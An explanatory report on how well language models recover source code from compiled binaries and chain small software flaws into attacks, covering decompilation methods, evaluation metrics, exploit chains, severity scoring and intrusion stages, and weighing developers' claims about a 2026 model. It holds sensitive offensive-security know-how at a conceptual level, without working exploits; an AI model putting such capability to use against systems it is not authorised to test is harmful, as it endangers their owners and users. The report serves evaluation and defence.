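# How well AI can recover source code from software and combine small flaws into attacks

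## What is claimed, and the background needed to judge it

Most commercial software reaches its users as a binary, a program in the machine code that a processor runs. The maker usually keeps the source code, the text the programmers wrote. Reverse engineering means working out how a program operates from its binary. Someone who understands a program can look for its flaws, whether to repair them or to break in. For a long time this was slow work for specialists. Since about 2024, researchers have applied large language models (AI systems that produce text and computer code) to parts of it. In 2026, AI developers began to report that their general-purpose models could do much of the work unaided and then turn the flaws they found into attacks.

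Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, made the best-known of these reports on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It limited access to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix widely used software before others had similar tools. The announcement and related documents contain three claims, each of which could be true even if the other two were false.

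One claim concerns source recovery, which means producing readable source code that does what a given binary does. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call the model "extremely capable" of taking a stripped binary (one without its function and variable names) and reconstructing plausible source code. They then searched that code for flaws.

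The claim about networks comes instead from Anthropic's system card for the model, a document describing the tests behind its release. The card includes outside partners' results on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks. The model completed an attack on a simulated corporate network that the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. The card gives no separate score for mapping the network. The claim is inferred from the completed attack, since nobody could finish such a range without working out which machines it contained and how they connected.

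Finally, Carlini and colleagues report that the model gained full control of a computer by combining flaws, none of which was enough alone. They count nearly a dozen such cases in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

### What a binary keeps and what it loses

A compiler translates source code into machine code. The processor needs only instructions and addresses, so comments disappear, along with most names and much of the information about types, such as whether a number stands for a price, a date or a position in memory (*A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*, 2026). Where the source code refers to the balance field of a customer record, the machine code has only a fixed distance from the start of that record. *Behavioral Containment* (2026) reports that software makers commonly remove the table of internal function names as a last step, so an analyst must work out from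 the machine code where each function begins and ends. Compilers also copy the body of one function into another to make the program run faster, so a single compiled function may contain pieces of several from the source.

The two short texts below, in the programming language C, differ in their names, their structure and their comments.

```c
unsigned add(unsigned x, unsigned y) {
    return x + y;
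}

unsigned refill(unsigned missing, unsigned stock) {
    while (missing > 0) {      // put the bottles back one by one
        stock = stock + 1;
        missing = missing - 1;
    }
    return stock;
}
```

An optimising compiler can reduce differently written routines to the same single instruction. *You can't fool the optimiser* (Godbolt, 2025) gives four routines that add two numbers, including one with a loop and one that calls itself, and all four compile to the same addition instruction.

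Anyone who has only that instruction cannot tell which source text it came from. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Superset Decompilation* that "a single binary may admit many source programs". The instruction's effect is certain, however, because the processor works from the instruction alone. The original text therefore cannot be recovered with certainty, but the binary contains all of the program's behaviour. A claim of source recovery is a claim about behaviour and readability, and a recovered program may still be a complete success even if it looks nothing like the original.

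Conventional decompilers, such as Ghidra and Hex-Rays, use fixed rules to turn machine code back into something resembling source code. According to *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the tool usually lists the machine instructions, translates them into a simplified intermediate form, traces how data and control pass through the program, guesses at types, and prints rough C-like text called pseudo-C. This output is hard to read, but its gaps are easy to see. For example, a function appears as `FUN_0013a1f0` and a variable as `uVar1`. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) treats these placeholders as a useful signal of what the analysis left unresolved.

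A language model fills the same gaps with probable names and types, based on the code in its training data. The guesses are often good, and the resulting code is far easier to follow. But Kohli and colleagues point out that a model may write code that looks flawless and behaves slightly differently from the binary. Readers cannot see such errors, so researchers test for them. A common measure is the re-execution rate, the share of recovered functions that compile, run and pass the supplied input and output tests. Code that compiles can still behave incorrectly. Liu and colleagues report that when they ran their own rule-based decompiler on GNU coreutils, a standard set of command-line tools, 93% of the output recompiled but it passed 7% of the test suite.

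### Flaws, exploits and chains

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities look harmless until someone combines them with others.

In August 2012, attackers combined small flaws at Amazon and Apple to remotely erase the phone, tablet and laptop of Mat Honan, a technology reporter. They telephoned Amazon and got into his account by giving his name, e-mail address and postal address, according to IAPP's *Amazon Apple Address Security Loopholes* (2012). The account showed the last four digits of his credit card, which Apple's telephone support accepted as proof of identity. Displaying those digits does little damage by itself, and Apple's check would have worked if they had stayed private. Honan's *How Apple and Amazon Security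 Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking* (2012) described the accounts as "daisy-chained together". Both companies changed their telephone procedures afterwards.

Security researchers would call this an exploit chain, a sequence of vulnerabilities in which each supplies what the next one needs. A primitive is the single forbidden action that one vulnerability lets an attacker perform. At Amazon, the primitive was reading four digits. In an operating system, it might be reading or writing a piece of protected memory. Carlini and colleagues explain why attackers need more than one primitive in an operating system. Linux places its kernel at a random location in memory, so an attacker who can only write doesn't know where to write. The attacker can use a second flaw, one that allows reading, to find the kernel first.

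Reports about AI and security use several easily confused terms for the stages between finding a flaw and completing an attack. A proof of concept shows that a flaw exists and that an attacker's input can reach it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this does not establish that anyone could use the flaw to do harm. Turning the flaw into a primitive is harder, and joining primitives into a complete attack is harder still. A count of "vulnerabilities found" may refer to any of these stages.

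A zero-day is an unfixed vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about. An N-day is a publicly known vulnerability with a fix that many systems have not yet installed. N-days do a great deal of damage, partly because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. Tests on N-days are weaker evidence of a model's ability, because the model may have been trained on a published exploit. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview did refer to published walkthroughs in a few cases. Tests on zero-days rule out that explanation, but researchers cannot responsibly publish the details until the maker has fixed the flaw.

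### How severity scores handle chains

Organisations usually have more known flaws than they can fix at once, and many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10, to decide which to fix first. Scores below 4.0 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 and above critical. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident teams, owns the system. The base score reflects the flaw's own properties and doesn't account for where the affected machine is located or whether anyone is attacking it, so FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns against using it alone to assess risk.

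The guide also says that CVSS rates vulnerabilities individually, and that an analyst should count only the harm an attacker could confidently achieve with the flaw being scored. For example, if a web server discloses its administrator's password to anyone who asks, the analyst should record only a loss of confidentiality, because nothing in the description shows that the attacker has anywhere to enter the password. This rule is reasonable for a single flaw, but it means that a list sorted by base score will not show which flaws can be combined in an attack.

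FIRST offers guidance on scoring chains of flaws, but no formal metric. An analyst may describe a chain by combining the easiest attack conditions with the worst consequences, and should list each flaw and its score beside the result. The guide illustrates this with two flaws, A and B.

| | What the attacker needs | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw A | An ordinary account on the machine | High |
| Flaw B | A remote connection, and some action by a user of the machine | Low |
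| B, then A | The same as for B | High |

Elsewhere the guide gives a score of 8.5 to a flaw with the same ratings as flaw A, so A is hardly minor by the standard's own measure. But a remote attacker cannot reach A without B. A report about chaining can therefore call a flaw "minor" because its score is low, or only because it is of no use to a particular attacker alone, which is a much weaker meaning. In either case, someone has to notice that B supplies what A requires. FIRST leaves that to the analyst, and AI developers say their models can now make this judgement.

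### The stages of a network intrusion

An intruder usually wants more than control of one machine. ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, sorts attackers' methods by purpose. Knowing six of those purposes is enough to follow most accounts of an intrusion.

1. First access puts the attacker on one machine in the network, perhaps through outdated software or a stolen password.
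2. Mapping, which MITRE calls discovery, establishes what other machines exist, what runs on them and which accounts can log in where.
3. Credential theft yields account names and passwords.
4. Lateral movement takes the attacker from one compromised machine to others on the same network.
5. Privilege escalation turns limited rights on a machine into full control of it. Intruders can often enter and explore without such rights but need them to finish, according to CISA's *Credential Access (TA0006)*, a page from the US government's cyber security agency.
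6. The goal may be to copy data out, or to alter, interrupt or destroy systems.

Real intrusions do not follow this order. An attacker may escalate privileges before moving to another machine, and usually maps the network again from each new machine because different parts of it are visible from each one.

The links in a network attack also differ from those in an attack on a single program. They can include a password that works on two machines or a careless setting. The partners' cyber ranges contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials, so a model could do well there without discovering a zero-day or reading a binary, even if it was poor at source recovery. Each stage also gives defenders who are watching a chance to notice the intruder, so whether the network is monitored can matter as much as the number of machines.

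### The kinds of evidence

The evidence comes from laboratory benchmarks, developers' demonstrations, outside checks, trials and simulations on networks, and records of real intrusions. To judge any of it, readers need to know who ran the test, on what target, with what help, and against what defences.

Models can get several kinds of help. In these tests they mostly work as agents, running tools and acting over many steps toward a goal. The software around the model, called a harness, provides the tools, instructions and memory, and a better harness can improve the result without any change to the model. The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, and a larger budget can also improve the result. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit in the partners' tests. People also help by choosing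 the target or pointing to the flaw.

Benchmarks are good for comparing models because they give many models the same tasks and score them the same way. Their designers also decide how much information the models receive. In ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of 898 flaws that the software's makers have already fixed, the model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Cheng and colleagues also report that certain security defences are switched off in the standard runs. A high score on ExploitGym is therefore evidence that a model can write exploits for known flaws under favourable conditions.

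Developers can demonstrate their AI on real, fully defended software, but they choose which cases to show. In April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unfixed, so it withheld the details. For some flaws, it published cryptographic fingerprints of the withheld files. Once the files are released, readers can use the fingerprints to confirm that the files existed at that date, but until then the fingerprints are no evidence of what the files contain. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that outsiders cannot tell whether the published successes are typical without knowing the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output.

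Outside checks reduce selection bias when testers have access to both the model and the target software. Such checks are harder to arrange for closed-source software. In *Taking the Myth Out of Claude Mythos*, ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, accordingly finds that the public evidence is well documented for open-source results but much less so for reverse engineering.

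Tests on networks cover a whole intrusion, but often nobody is defending the network. Anthropic limits its conclusion from the partners' ranges to small company networks with weak security, and says that the ranges lacked defensive tools common in real networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview and found that it surpassed earlier models but could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

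In a real intrusion, the target and its defences are genuine, but it can be hard to tell how much of the work a model did and how much its operators did. Investigators reconstruct the attack from logs and leftover files, which may show every machine the attacker reached without showing who did what.

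## Laboratory tests of source recovery, one function at a time

Most laboratory tests of source recovery work on single functions, because a function is the smallest piece of a program that researchers can compile and run on its own. They take a C function whose source they have, compile it, and give a model only what a reverse engineer could extract from the binary. They then compile the model's code and run it on inputs whose correct outputs they know. Nobody has to judge the code by eye, and researchers can compare many methods on the same set of functions.

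Kohli and colleagues searched the literature from 2020 to July 2026 and found 18 methods that use language models in this way, all published since 2024. The methods differ mainly in what they give the model and whether they let it correct its output.

### From translation to repair

The simplest design treats source recovery as translation. A disassembler lists the function's machine instructions in a text form called assembly, and a model trained on pairs of assembly and source code translates them into C in one pass. *LLM4Decompile* (2024), by Hanzhuo Tan and colleagues, introduced the first open family of models built for this task. One model, with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), correctly recovered 45.4% of the functions in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises adapted to C. On ExeBench, a set of C functions from real software, it recovered 18.0%.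 Both results were more than double those of Ghidra and GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model.

Assembly is hard for a language model to work with. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ASAP* that it is much longer than the source code it came from and looks little like the text and code in a model's training data. Each processor family also has its own assembly language.

Tan and colleagues therefore also trained models to rewrite Ghidra's pseudo-C, in which the conventional decompiler has already reconstructed the loops and branches. These models did 16.2% better than the direct translators. Most later methods also start from pseudo-C. DeGPT (2024) gives a general-purpose model three roles in turn: choosing what kind of edit to make, proposing the edit, and accepting or rejecting it. SK2Decompile (2026) uses two specially trained models, one to recover the structure of the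 code and one to choose names. FidelityGPT (2026) finds passages that the decompiler has probably distorted and corrects them using a stored collection of similar cases.

A model that starts from pseudo-C tends to keep the decompiler's mistakes. For example, processors have different instructions for comparing numbers that can be negative and numbers that cannot. If the decompiler picks the wrong type, the pseudo-C looks plausible but fails on negative inputs. Human reverse engineers check the assembly in such cases, and Zhuang and colleagues designed ASAP to do something similar. It condenses the assembly into a short sequence of numerical vectors, which the model receives along with the pseudo-C. During training, the researchers hid parts of the pseudo-C so that the model could not succeed just by tidying it up. Averaged over HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short exercises, ASAP reached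 a re-execution rate of 71.9%, against 64.7% for SK2Decompile. The rate fell by 11.2 percentage points when the researchers substituted assembly from an unrelated function, so the model was using the assembly.

None of these methods runs the recovered code. DecLLM (2025) was an early exception. It returned compiler errors and failed tests to the model for up to fifteen rounds. Several teams adopted such repair loops in 2026. *Constraint-Guided Multi-Agent Decompilation for Executable Binary Recovery* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, Agent4Decompile.

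1. A conventional decompiler produces a first draft.
2. A parser checks the draft's syntax. If it finds errors, a model receives the error messages and rewrites the code.
3. A compiler checks types and declarations, and the model again repairs whatever the compiler rejects.
4. The compiled code runs on test inputs. If its outputs differ from the original's, the model receives up to two failed tests, each with the expected and the actual output.

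After each repair, the checks start again from the syntax. The loop allows seven rounds but needed only about two on average.

*AutoDecompiler* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error that only the last of these checks would catch. The original function takes a number and returns a list of that length, starting with the number and rising in steps of two. For an input of 3, the correct list is 3, 5, 7. The model's first version was readable and compiled without errors, but it calculated the later entries as `(i + 1) * 2 + size` and returned 3, 7, 9. After receiving the failed test, the model changed the formula to `i * 2 + a1`, where `a1` is the input, and the output was correct. Liu and colleagues trained their model to get better at such repairs, rather than only prompting it to make them. They used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and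 penalised revisions that undid earlier progress.

A reverse engineer with an unfamiliar binary has no test suite, but if they can run the binary, they can see what it returns for a given input. They still need a good set of inputs. Kohli, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *CHISEL-ing Back Source Code with AI-enabled Iterative Recovery*, generate these with a fuzzer, a tool that tries large numbers of varied inputs. Their system, CHISEL, runs the original and recovered functions side by side and gives the model feedback on where they differ.

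A repair loop follows a fixed script, whereas in an agent the model chooses each next step, such as inspecting the assembly again, running an experiment or rewriting the code. Kohli and colleagues note that Agent4Decompile is a scripted loop despite its name, and they found only one true agent among the 18 methods. Its developer, Charles Cao, used an off-the-shelf coding agent to recover the software of AVR microcontrollers, small processors built into devices. The agent recompiled its drafts and compared their behaviour with the original's in a simulator. Reverse-engineering agents usually also rely on conventional decompilers, most often Ghidra or IDA Pro, according to *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026).

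### What the scores measure

Kohli and colleagues counted 53 different measures in 22 papers, so most published results are hard to compare. Five of the measures are enough to follow the main findings.

The recompilation rate is the share of recovered functions that a compiler accepts. This is a low bar, because a function can compile separately and still be unusable in a program. The program has to pass it the right number of arguments, of the right types, and has to know what type of result to expect. Together these make up the function's calling interface. Suppose that a function calculates an average from a list of prices and the number of prices in the list, and that a model recovers it with a different interface:

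```c
double average(double *prices, int count);   // original
double average(long data);                   // recovered
```

The recovered version may compile on its own, but a program that passes it a list and a number cannot use it. The measure called recompilation with the correct calling interface counts only functions that compile together with the program that calls them.

The re-execution rate, which also requires the correct output in every test, can never exceed either of the other two rates:

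re-execution ≤ recompilation with the correct interface ≤ recompilation

A function can pass a test only if it compiles together with the test program that calls it, which requires that the function compiles at all. Every function that counts towards re-execution therefore counts towards the other two rates as well. A wide gap between the two recompilation rates means that the model often gets the interface wrong, and a wide gap between the correct-interface rate and re-execution means that functions run but return wrong results.

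Byte-wise match is stricter. The tester recompiles the recovered function with the original compiler and settings, then compares the result with the original machine code byte by byte, ignoring places where addresses will be filled in later. A match is very strong evidence that the recovery is correct, since the processor will execute the same instructions. But two correct versions of a function can compile to different instructions, so a mismatch is weak evidence of failure. Some projects still aim for an exact match across a whole program. *Matching Decompilation as a Verifier-Guided Task for Human-Centered Coding Agents* describes a system in which coding agents work towards such matches while people supervise and decide questions of style and legality.

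Kohli and colleagues measure readability with an index called R2I, which combines 31 features of the code into one number. They subtract the index of the decompiler's pseudo-C from that of the recovered code, so a positive result means the model made the code easier to read by this standard. The index is a formula, and a human analyst might judge the code differently.

Anthropic used source recovery to find security flaws, but none of these five measures shows whether someone could find a flaw in the recovered code. An analyst can sometimes learn what they need from a function that fails to compile. They can also be misled by a function that passes every test, if the tests miss an error in an unusual case that an attacker would exploit.

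### The comparison of October 2026

Kohli and colleagues published the broadest test of these methods in October 2026. They started from 2,134 ExeBench functions, kept the 1,324 that compiled and passed their tests on every processor in the study, and chose 500 that covered the range of difficulty. They rated a function as more difficult if it used a wider variety of operators, such as addition or comparison, and if it reused each value more often. They compiled each of the 500 functions for each of nine processor architectures at five optimisation levels, both with and without symbols (the names of functions and variables), for a total of 45,000 samples.

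The tests covered seven methods, one in two versions. Methods that come with their own trained model used it. The others all used Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters, so that differences among them would come from the method rather than the model. Two of the seven not mentioned so far, Nova and SCCDEC, work from assembly. Nova is a model trained specially on assembly. SCCDEC recompiles its own first draft and uses the resulting pair of assembly and source code as a worked example for a second attempt.

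| Method | Starts from | Compiles with correct interface | Re-execution | Byte-wise match | Readability compared with pseudo-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | Pseudo-C | 64% | 58% | 22% | +0.05 |
| FidelityGPT | Pseudo-C | 47% | 35% | 17% | +0.42 |
| SK2Decompile | Pseudo-C | 53% | 33% | 19% | +0.33 |
| LLM4Decompile, refining version | Pseudo-C | 42% | 26% | 14% | +0.10 |
| DeGPT | Pseudo-C | 30% | 25% | 10% | +0.31 |
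| SCCDEC | Assembly | 18% | 7% | 6% | −0.33 |
| LLM4Decompile, direct version | Assembly | 14% | 5% | 4% | −0.47 |
| Nova | Assembly | 9% | 3% | 3% | −0.29 |

Agent4Decompile is much better than the other methods in the table at reproducing a function's behaviour. About nine in ten of the functions it recovered with a correct interface also passed their tests, compared with roughly six in ten for SK2Decompile. But it is the only method in the table that receives compiler errors and failed tests, so part of its lead may come from this extra information. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues on a smaller set of binaries suggests how much the tests contribute. With only syntax and compiler errors as feedback, 99% to 100% of the recovered functions compiled but only 32% to 42% re-executed, depending on the decompiler. Adding failed tests raised re-execution to between 43% and 50%.

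The repairs reduce readability. Agent4Decompile's code is hardly easier to read than the pseudo-C it started from, whereas FidelityGPT and SK2Decompile improve it considerably. Kohli and colleagues attribute this to the extra code that a model adds to satisfy the compiler. The choice of tool therefore depends on whether an analyst wants to recompile and run a program or mainly to read it.

The assembly-based models learned from the assembly of x86-64 processors, the usual kind in desktop computers and servers. They re-executed 22% to 26% of functions on x86-64 code but scored close to zero on most of the other eight architectures, which made their averages very low. Methods that start from pseudo-C avoid most of this problem because Ghidra's output looks much the same whichever processor the program was built for. Pseudo-C methods also did better on x86-64, where Agent4Decompile reached 64%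 and the others between 31% and 39%.

### What makes recovery harder

Optimisation lowers the re-execution rate for all the leading methods. The rate fell from 64% with no optimisation to 54% at the highest level for Agent4Decompile, and from 42% to 30% for SK2Decompile. Byte-wise match rose at first, with Agent4Decompile matching 10% of unoptimised functions and 28% at the first level of optimisation. This is probably because an optimising compiler turns many differently written versions of a function into the same instructions, as in Godbolt's example of the four addition routines. A recovered function is then more likely to match even if its text is unlike the original.

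Code for microcontrollers is even harder to recover. Two of the nine architectures use Thumb2, a compact instruction set common in small connected devices. Agent4Decompile re-executed about 41% of functions on these two and 61% to 68% on the other seven. This gap matters because source recovery helps people maintain old devices like these and find flaws in them.

Studies disagree about how much removing symbols affects recovery. In the comparison by Kohli and colleagues, it made almost no difference to the leading methods, with Agent4Decompile going from 59% to 58%. Kohli, Sikdar and colleagues found a much larger effect with CHISEL, which re-executed 86.7% of functions with symbols and 72.9% without. They traced many of the errors to the calling interface. Stripping removes information that Ghidra needs to identify a function's arguments, and CHISEL's fuzzer cannot detect the resulting mistakes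 because it tests each function through the interface the model recovered. The larger comparison, by Kohli and colleagues, assumed that the correct interface was available elsewhere in the program's code. Someone analyzing an unfamiliar stripped binary cannot count on that, so CHISEL's result is probably the better guide for them.

The largest losses came from programming languages other than C. Kohli and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, translate 50 of the C functions into five other languages, and checked the translations with the original tests. They compiled the functions for x86-64 at two optimisation levels, removed the symbols, and asked Gemma 4 31B to recover them, with one round of compiler feedback. The model had to write in the original language in one version of the task and in C in the other.

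| Language of the original | Re-execution when recovered in the same language | Re-execution when recovered as C |
|---|---|---|
| C | 59% | – |
| Go | 16% | 7% |
| C++ | 12% | 27% |
| Fortran | 11% | 29% |
| Rust | 1% | 10% |
| Ada | 1% | 13% |

Each figure is based on 100 samples, so the 1% for Rust is a single success. It is also a weaker measure of how well the model understands Rust code than it seems. Nearly all the recovered Rust functions compiled, but in 80% to 88% of the C++ and Rust cases the function's interface was wrong, so the test program could not call it to check its logic. Recovering the function as C worked better for every language except Go, but the results were still far below the 59% for functions originally written in C. Go and Rust binaries contain a lot of code that the language adds automatically, such as checks that a program stays within the bounds of a list,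 and the model struggled to express this code in plain C.

Conventional decompilers contribute to the problem because they produce C-like output whatever the original language. Starting from this pseudo-C instead of assembly raised re-execution by 64% in relative terms for functions written in C, but by only 16% for functions in the other languages when the model had to write C.

### What improves recovery

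Kohli and colleagues also varied one part of the process at a time, using the same 50 C functions at two optimisation levels. The form of the input mattered most. Gemma 4 31B recovered code that re-executed for 6% of functions when given the raw bytes, 25% when given assembly and 47% when given pseudo-C.

Larger models did better. With pseudo-C as input, the re-execution rate was 37% for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 and 47% for the 31-billion-parameter version. One round of compiler feedback raised the larger model's rate to 59%. The compiler doesn't check whether a function returns the right answer, so the gain must come from functions whose logic was already correct but that had failed to compile. Having the model review its own code without a compiler raised the rate from 47% to only 51%.

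Kohli, Sikdar and colleagues measured the value of feedback on longer functions (46 to 265 lines), again with Gemma 4 31B. With a single attempt and no feedback, the recovered code re-executed for 73.0% of the functions. Giving the model compiler errors raised this to 77.1%, and the complete CHISEL system reached 79.8%. A later, 9-billion-parameter version of LLM4Decompile reached 17.0% on the same functions. Gemma, a general-purpose model with no special training in decompilation, therefore did far better than the specialised model, and the repair loop added much less than changing the model.

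Scores from different studies cannot be compared directly, however. Agent4Decompile's re-execution rate was 40% to 46% in its developers' largest test, 58% in the comparison of October 2026, and 77.7% in the CHISEL study, even though the testers withheld the test suite from it. The functions, processors and test conditions all differed. A re-execution rate is useful mainly for comparison with other rates from the same experiment.

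### How far the results apply to stronger models

The October 2026 comparison is good evidence of which designs work better, but it is a poor measure of the most that AI can do. Its functions are mostly simple, and the methods handled them one at a time, whereas a reverse engineer has to understand how thousands of functions work together. ExeBench is also public and older than all the models in the study, so the models may have been trained on the original source code. Kohli and colleagues acknowledge this but say they are interested in the differences between methods. That is a fair defence of the ranking, but the absolute scores could still be too high.

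Other features of the study lower the scores. The general-purpose models were mid-sized open ones that a laboratory can run on its own machines, and they were much weaker than the strongest available. The study also included no agent, because Cao had not published the code for the only one that qualified.

Zhuang and colleagues tested two stronger commercial models on the same kind of task. The models received Ghidra's pseudo-C and had one attempt at each function, without feedback. Code recovered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 re-executed successfully for 85.7% of the HumanEval functions and 73.2% of those in MBPP, the highest scores in the study. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 76.4% and 67.8%, about the same as ASAP, which was trained specifically for the task. Between the lowest and highest optimisation levels, Claude Opus 4.8's HumanEval score fell by about 6 percentage points, while ASAP's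 fell by almost 23.

Both sets of exercises have been public for years, and Zhuang and colleagues warn that training data may have inflated the results. The exercises are also easier than real software. On BringUpBench, a collection of more substantial C programs, ASAP's re-execution rate was 34.4%, less than half its score on the exercises. Zhuang and colleagues do not report how the commercial models did on BringUpBench. The commercial models were also not the newest. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) had already tested those models' successors on whole programs written privately to rule out recall from training.

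In a November 2026 experiment reported in *Revisiting Re-executability*, Hu, Wang and Leach tested SymDec, an agent they built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The agent could inspect the binary, request comparisons with the original and rewrite its code up to three times. The 960 tasks came from 120 functions, drawn from two sources and each compiled for two architectures at four optimisation levels. Ghidra's unedited output passed all ten tests in 10.8% of the tasks from one source and 16.0% from the other. After the agent's repairs, 97.2% of all tasks passed.

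The agent had a good deal of help, since it received the correct calling interface, a common source of failures elsewhere, and could see the ten tests that determined its score. The result shows that an inexpensive model with tools and clear feedback can repair nearly any function of this size until it passes a known set of tests. However, when Hu and colleagues searched for further inputs, 4.5% of the first versions to pass all ten tests gave a different result from the original.

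## Whether recovered code behaves like the original

A function that takes a single 32-bit number has more than four billion possible inputs, and ten tests check only ten of them. A high re-execution rate is therefore weak evidence about how the recovered code handles untested inputs.

Conventional decompilers also make mistakes, but their placeholders usually show what they could not determine. For four bytes of unknown meaning, Hex-Rays prints `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)`. A language model might instead write `customer->balance`, which looks equally convincing whether or not it is correct.

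Chang Liu, Edward Raff and Kristopher Micinski measured the effect of such guesses in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, published in September 2026. They compared each recovered function with the original on a much larger set of inputs.

1. The system uses the original source code to write a driver, a small program that turns a file of bytes into arguments and calls the function.
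2. A fuzzer runs the original function for several minutes and builds up a varied collection of inputs. The collection is complete before any recovered code runs.
3. The recovered function replaces the original in the driver, without edits, and runs on the same inputs.
4. The system compares what the two versions return, what they write to memory and to the program's global variables, and whether they crash or fail to finish.

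A recovered function matches only if it agrees with the original on every input. A single difference means that it diverges.

The match rate is an upper bound on how many functions behave like the original, and the divergence rate is a lower bound on how many don't. A function may match only because the fuzzer never tried an input that would have exposed an error, or because the error affected a part of memory that the system doesn't compare. Hu and colleagues found differences in only 2.4% of test-passing functions by fuzzing, but in 4.5% of the same functions with a symbolic method. That method treats the inputs as unknowns and uses a mathematical solver to look for values that would make the two outputs differ.

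### An error that ten tests missed

ExeBench includes a function called `decode6`, which converts a position number into a column x and a row y on a grid. It divides the grid into vertical bands six columns wide, with whatever columns remain in the last band, and numbers the positions one band at a time. On a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high, the first two bands contain 48 positions each, so the last band, which has four columns, starts at position 96.

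The original code uses the fixed number 6 to calculate where a band starts and stores the current band's width in a variable, which changes to 4 for the last band. SK2Decompile's version uses one variable for both. When that variable changes to 4, the code calculates the start of the last band as if all the earlier bands had been four columns wide.

The table shows how both versions handle the input (100, 16, 8), which means position 100 on a grid of 16 columns and 8 rows. Bands, columns and rows are numbered from 0, division drops any remainder, and "mod" gives the remainder.

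| Step | Original | Recovered by SK2Decompile |
|---|---|---|
| Band | 100 ÷ (8 × 6) = 2 | 100 ÷ (8 × 6) = 2 |
| Width of this band | 16 − 2 × 6 = 4 | 16 − 2 × 6 = 4 |
| First position in the band | 2 × 8 × 6 = 96 | 2 × 8 × 4 = 64 |
| Distance from that position | 100 − 96 = 4 | 100 − 64 = 36 |
| Column x | 2 × 6 + (4 mod 4) = 12 | 2 × 4 + (36 mod 4) = 8 |
| Row y | 7 − 4 ÷ 4 = 6 | 7 − 36 ÷ 4 = −2 |

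The original returns (12, 6) and the recovered version returns (8, −2). None of the ten supplied tests reaches the last band, so the merged variable stays at 6 and the recovered version passes them all. It matched the original on only 70 of 100 generated inputs, while the unedited output of Ghidra and Hex-Rays matched on all 100. The grid has no row −2, so a program that stored a value at (8, −2) could write outside the grid's memory. Someone reading the recovered code might report a security flaw that the binary doesn't have.

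LLM4Decompile's code also passed the ten tests but contains a subtler mistake. To check whether a position is in the last band, the original divides the position by the size of a band. The recovered version multiplies instead, which is equivalent in ordinary arithmetic. But a signed 64-bit number cannot exceed about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. For a grid 10 billion columns wide and 1 billion rows high, the product is too large and wraps around to a negative number, so the function puts position 0 in the last band.

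A real program may never use a grid of that size, so some of the divergences that Liu, Raff and Micinski count could be harmless. But attackers look for extreme values like these, and the SK2Decompile error occurs even with small, ordinary ones.

### How often recovered code diverges

Liu, Raff and Micinski tested eight systems in nine configurations. Of 12,133 recovered functions that passed every supplied test, 4.9% behaved differently from the original on generated inputs. In 77% of those cases, the function returned or stored something different without crashing. Among systems with at least 20 passing functions, Nova had the highest rate, 13% on the HumanEval exercises.

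If the overall rate of 4.9% held for a program with 1,000 functions, about 50 would behave differently from the binary, and an analyst could not tell which ones from reading the code.

The researchers then took functions from open-source libraries on GitHub. These functions had no supplied tests and used more complicated data than the standard exercises. The table gives results as percentages of the 291 functions that the researchers could run. DeGPT used a newer model than in its original release. GLM-5.2 is a general-purpose open model.

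| System | Starts from | Compiled | Matched | Diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | Binary | 75% | 74% | 1% |
| DeGPT | Ghidra's output | 74% | 69% | 5% |
| LLM4Decompile | Ghidra's output | 90% | 62% | 28% |
| Hex-Rays | Binary | 81% | 78% | 3% |
| GLM-5.2 | Hex-Rays' output | 80% | 71% | 9% |
| SK2Decompile | Hex-Rays' output | 41% | 32% | 9% |

LLM4Decompile has the best compilation rate in the table but the second-worst match rate. It correctly reproduced 42 functions that Ghidra had not, but failed on 77 that Ghidra had reproduced correctly. Compilation rate therefore favors LLM4Decompile over Ghidra, even though Ghidra's output is more faithful to the original.

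Errors are more common where a system has made something up. Liu, Raff and Micinski looked for data fields, types and function calls that appeared in the recovered code but in neither the pseudo-C nor the original source. Among the GitHub functions that compiled, 53% of those with such an addition diverged, compared with 20% of the rest. The gap persisted among functions of similar length, but this doesn't prove that the additions caused the divergence, because many were only new names for real things, and difficult functions may lead to both guesses and errors. DeGPT edits pseudo-C in place and keeps most of its placeholders, and its results stayed close to Ghidra's.

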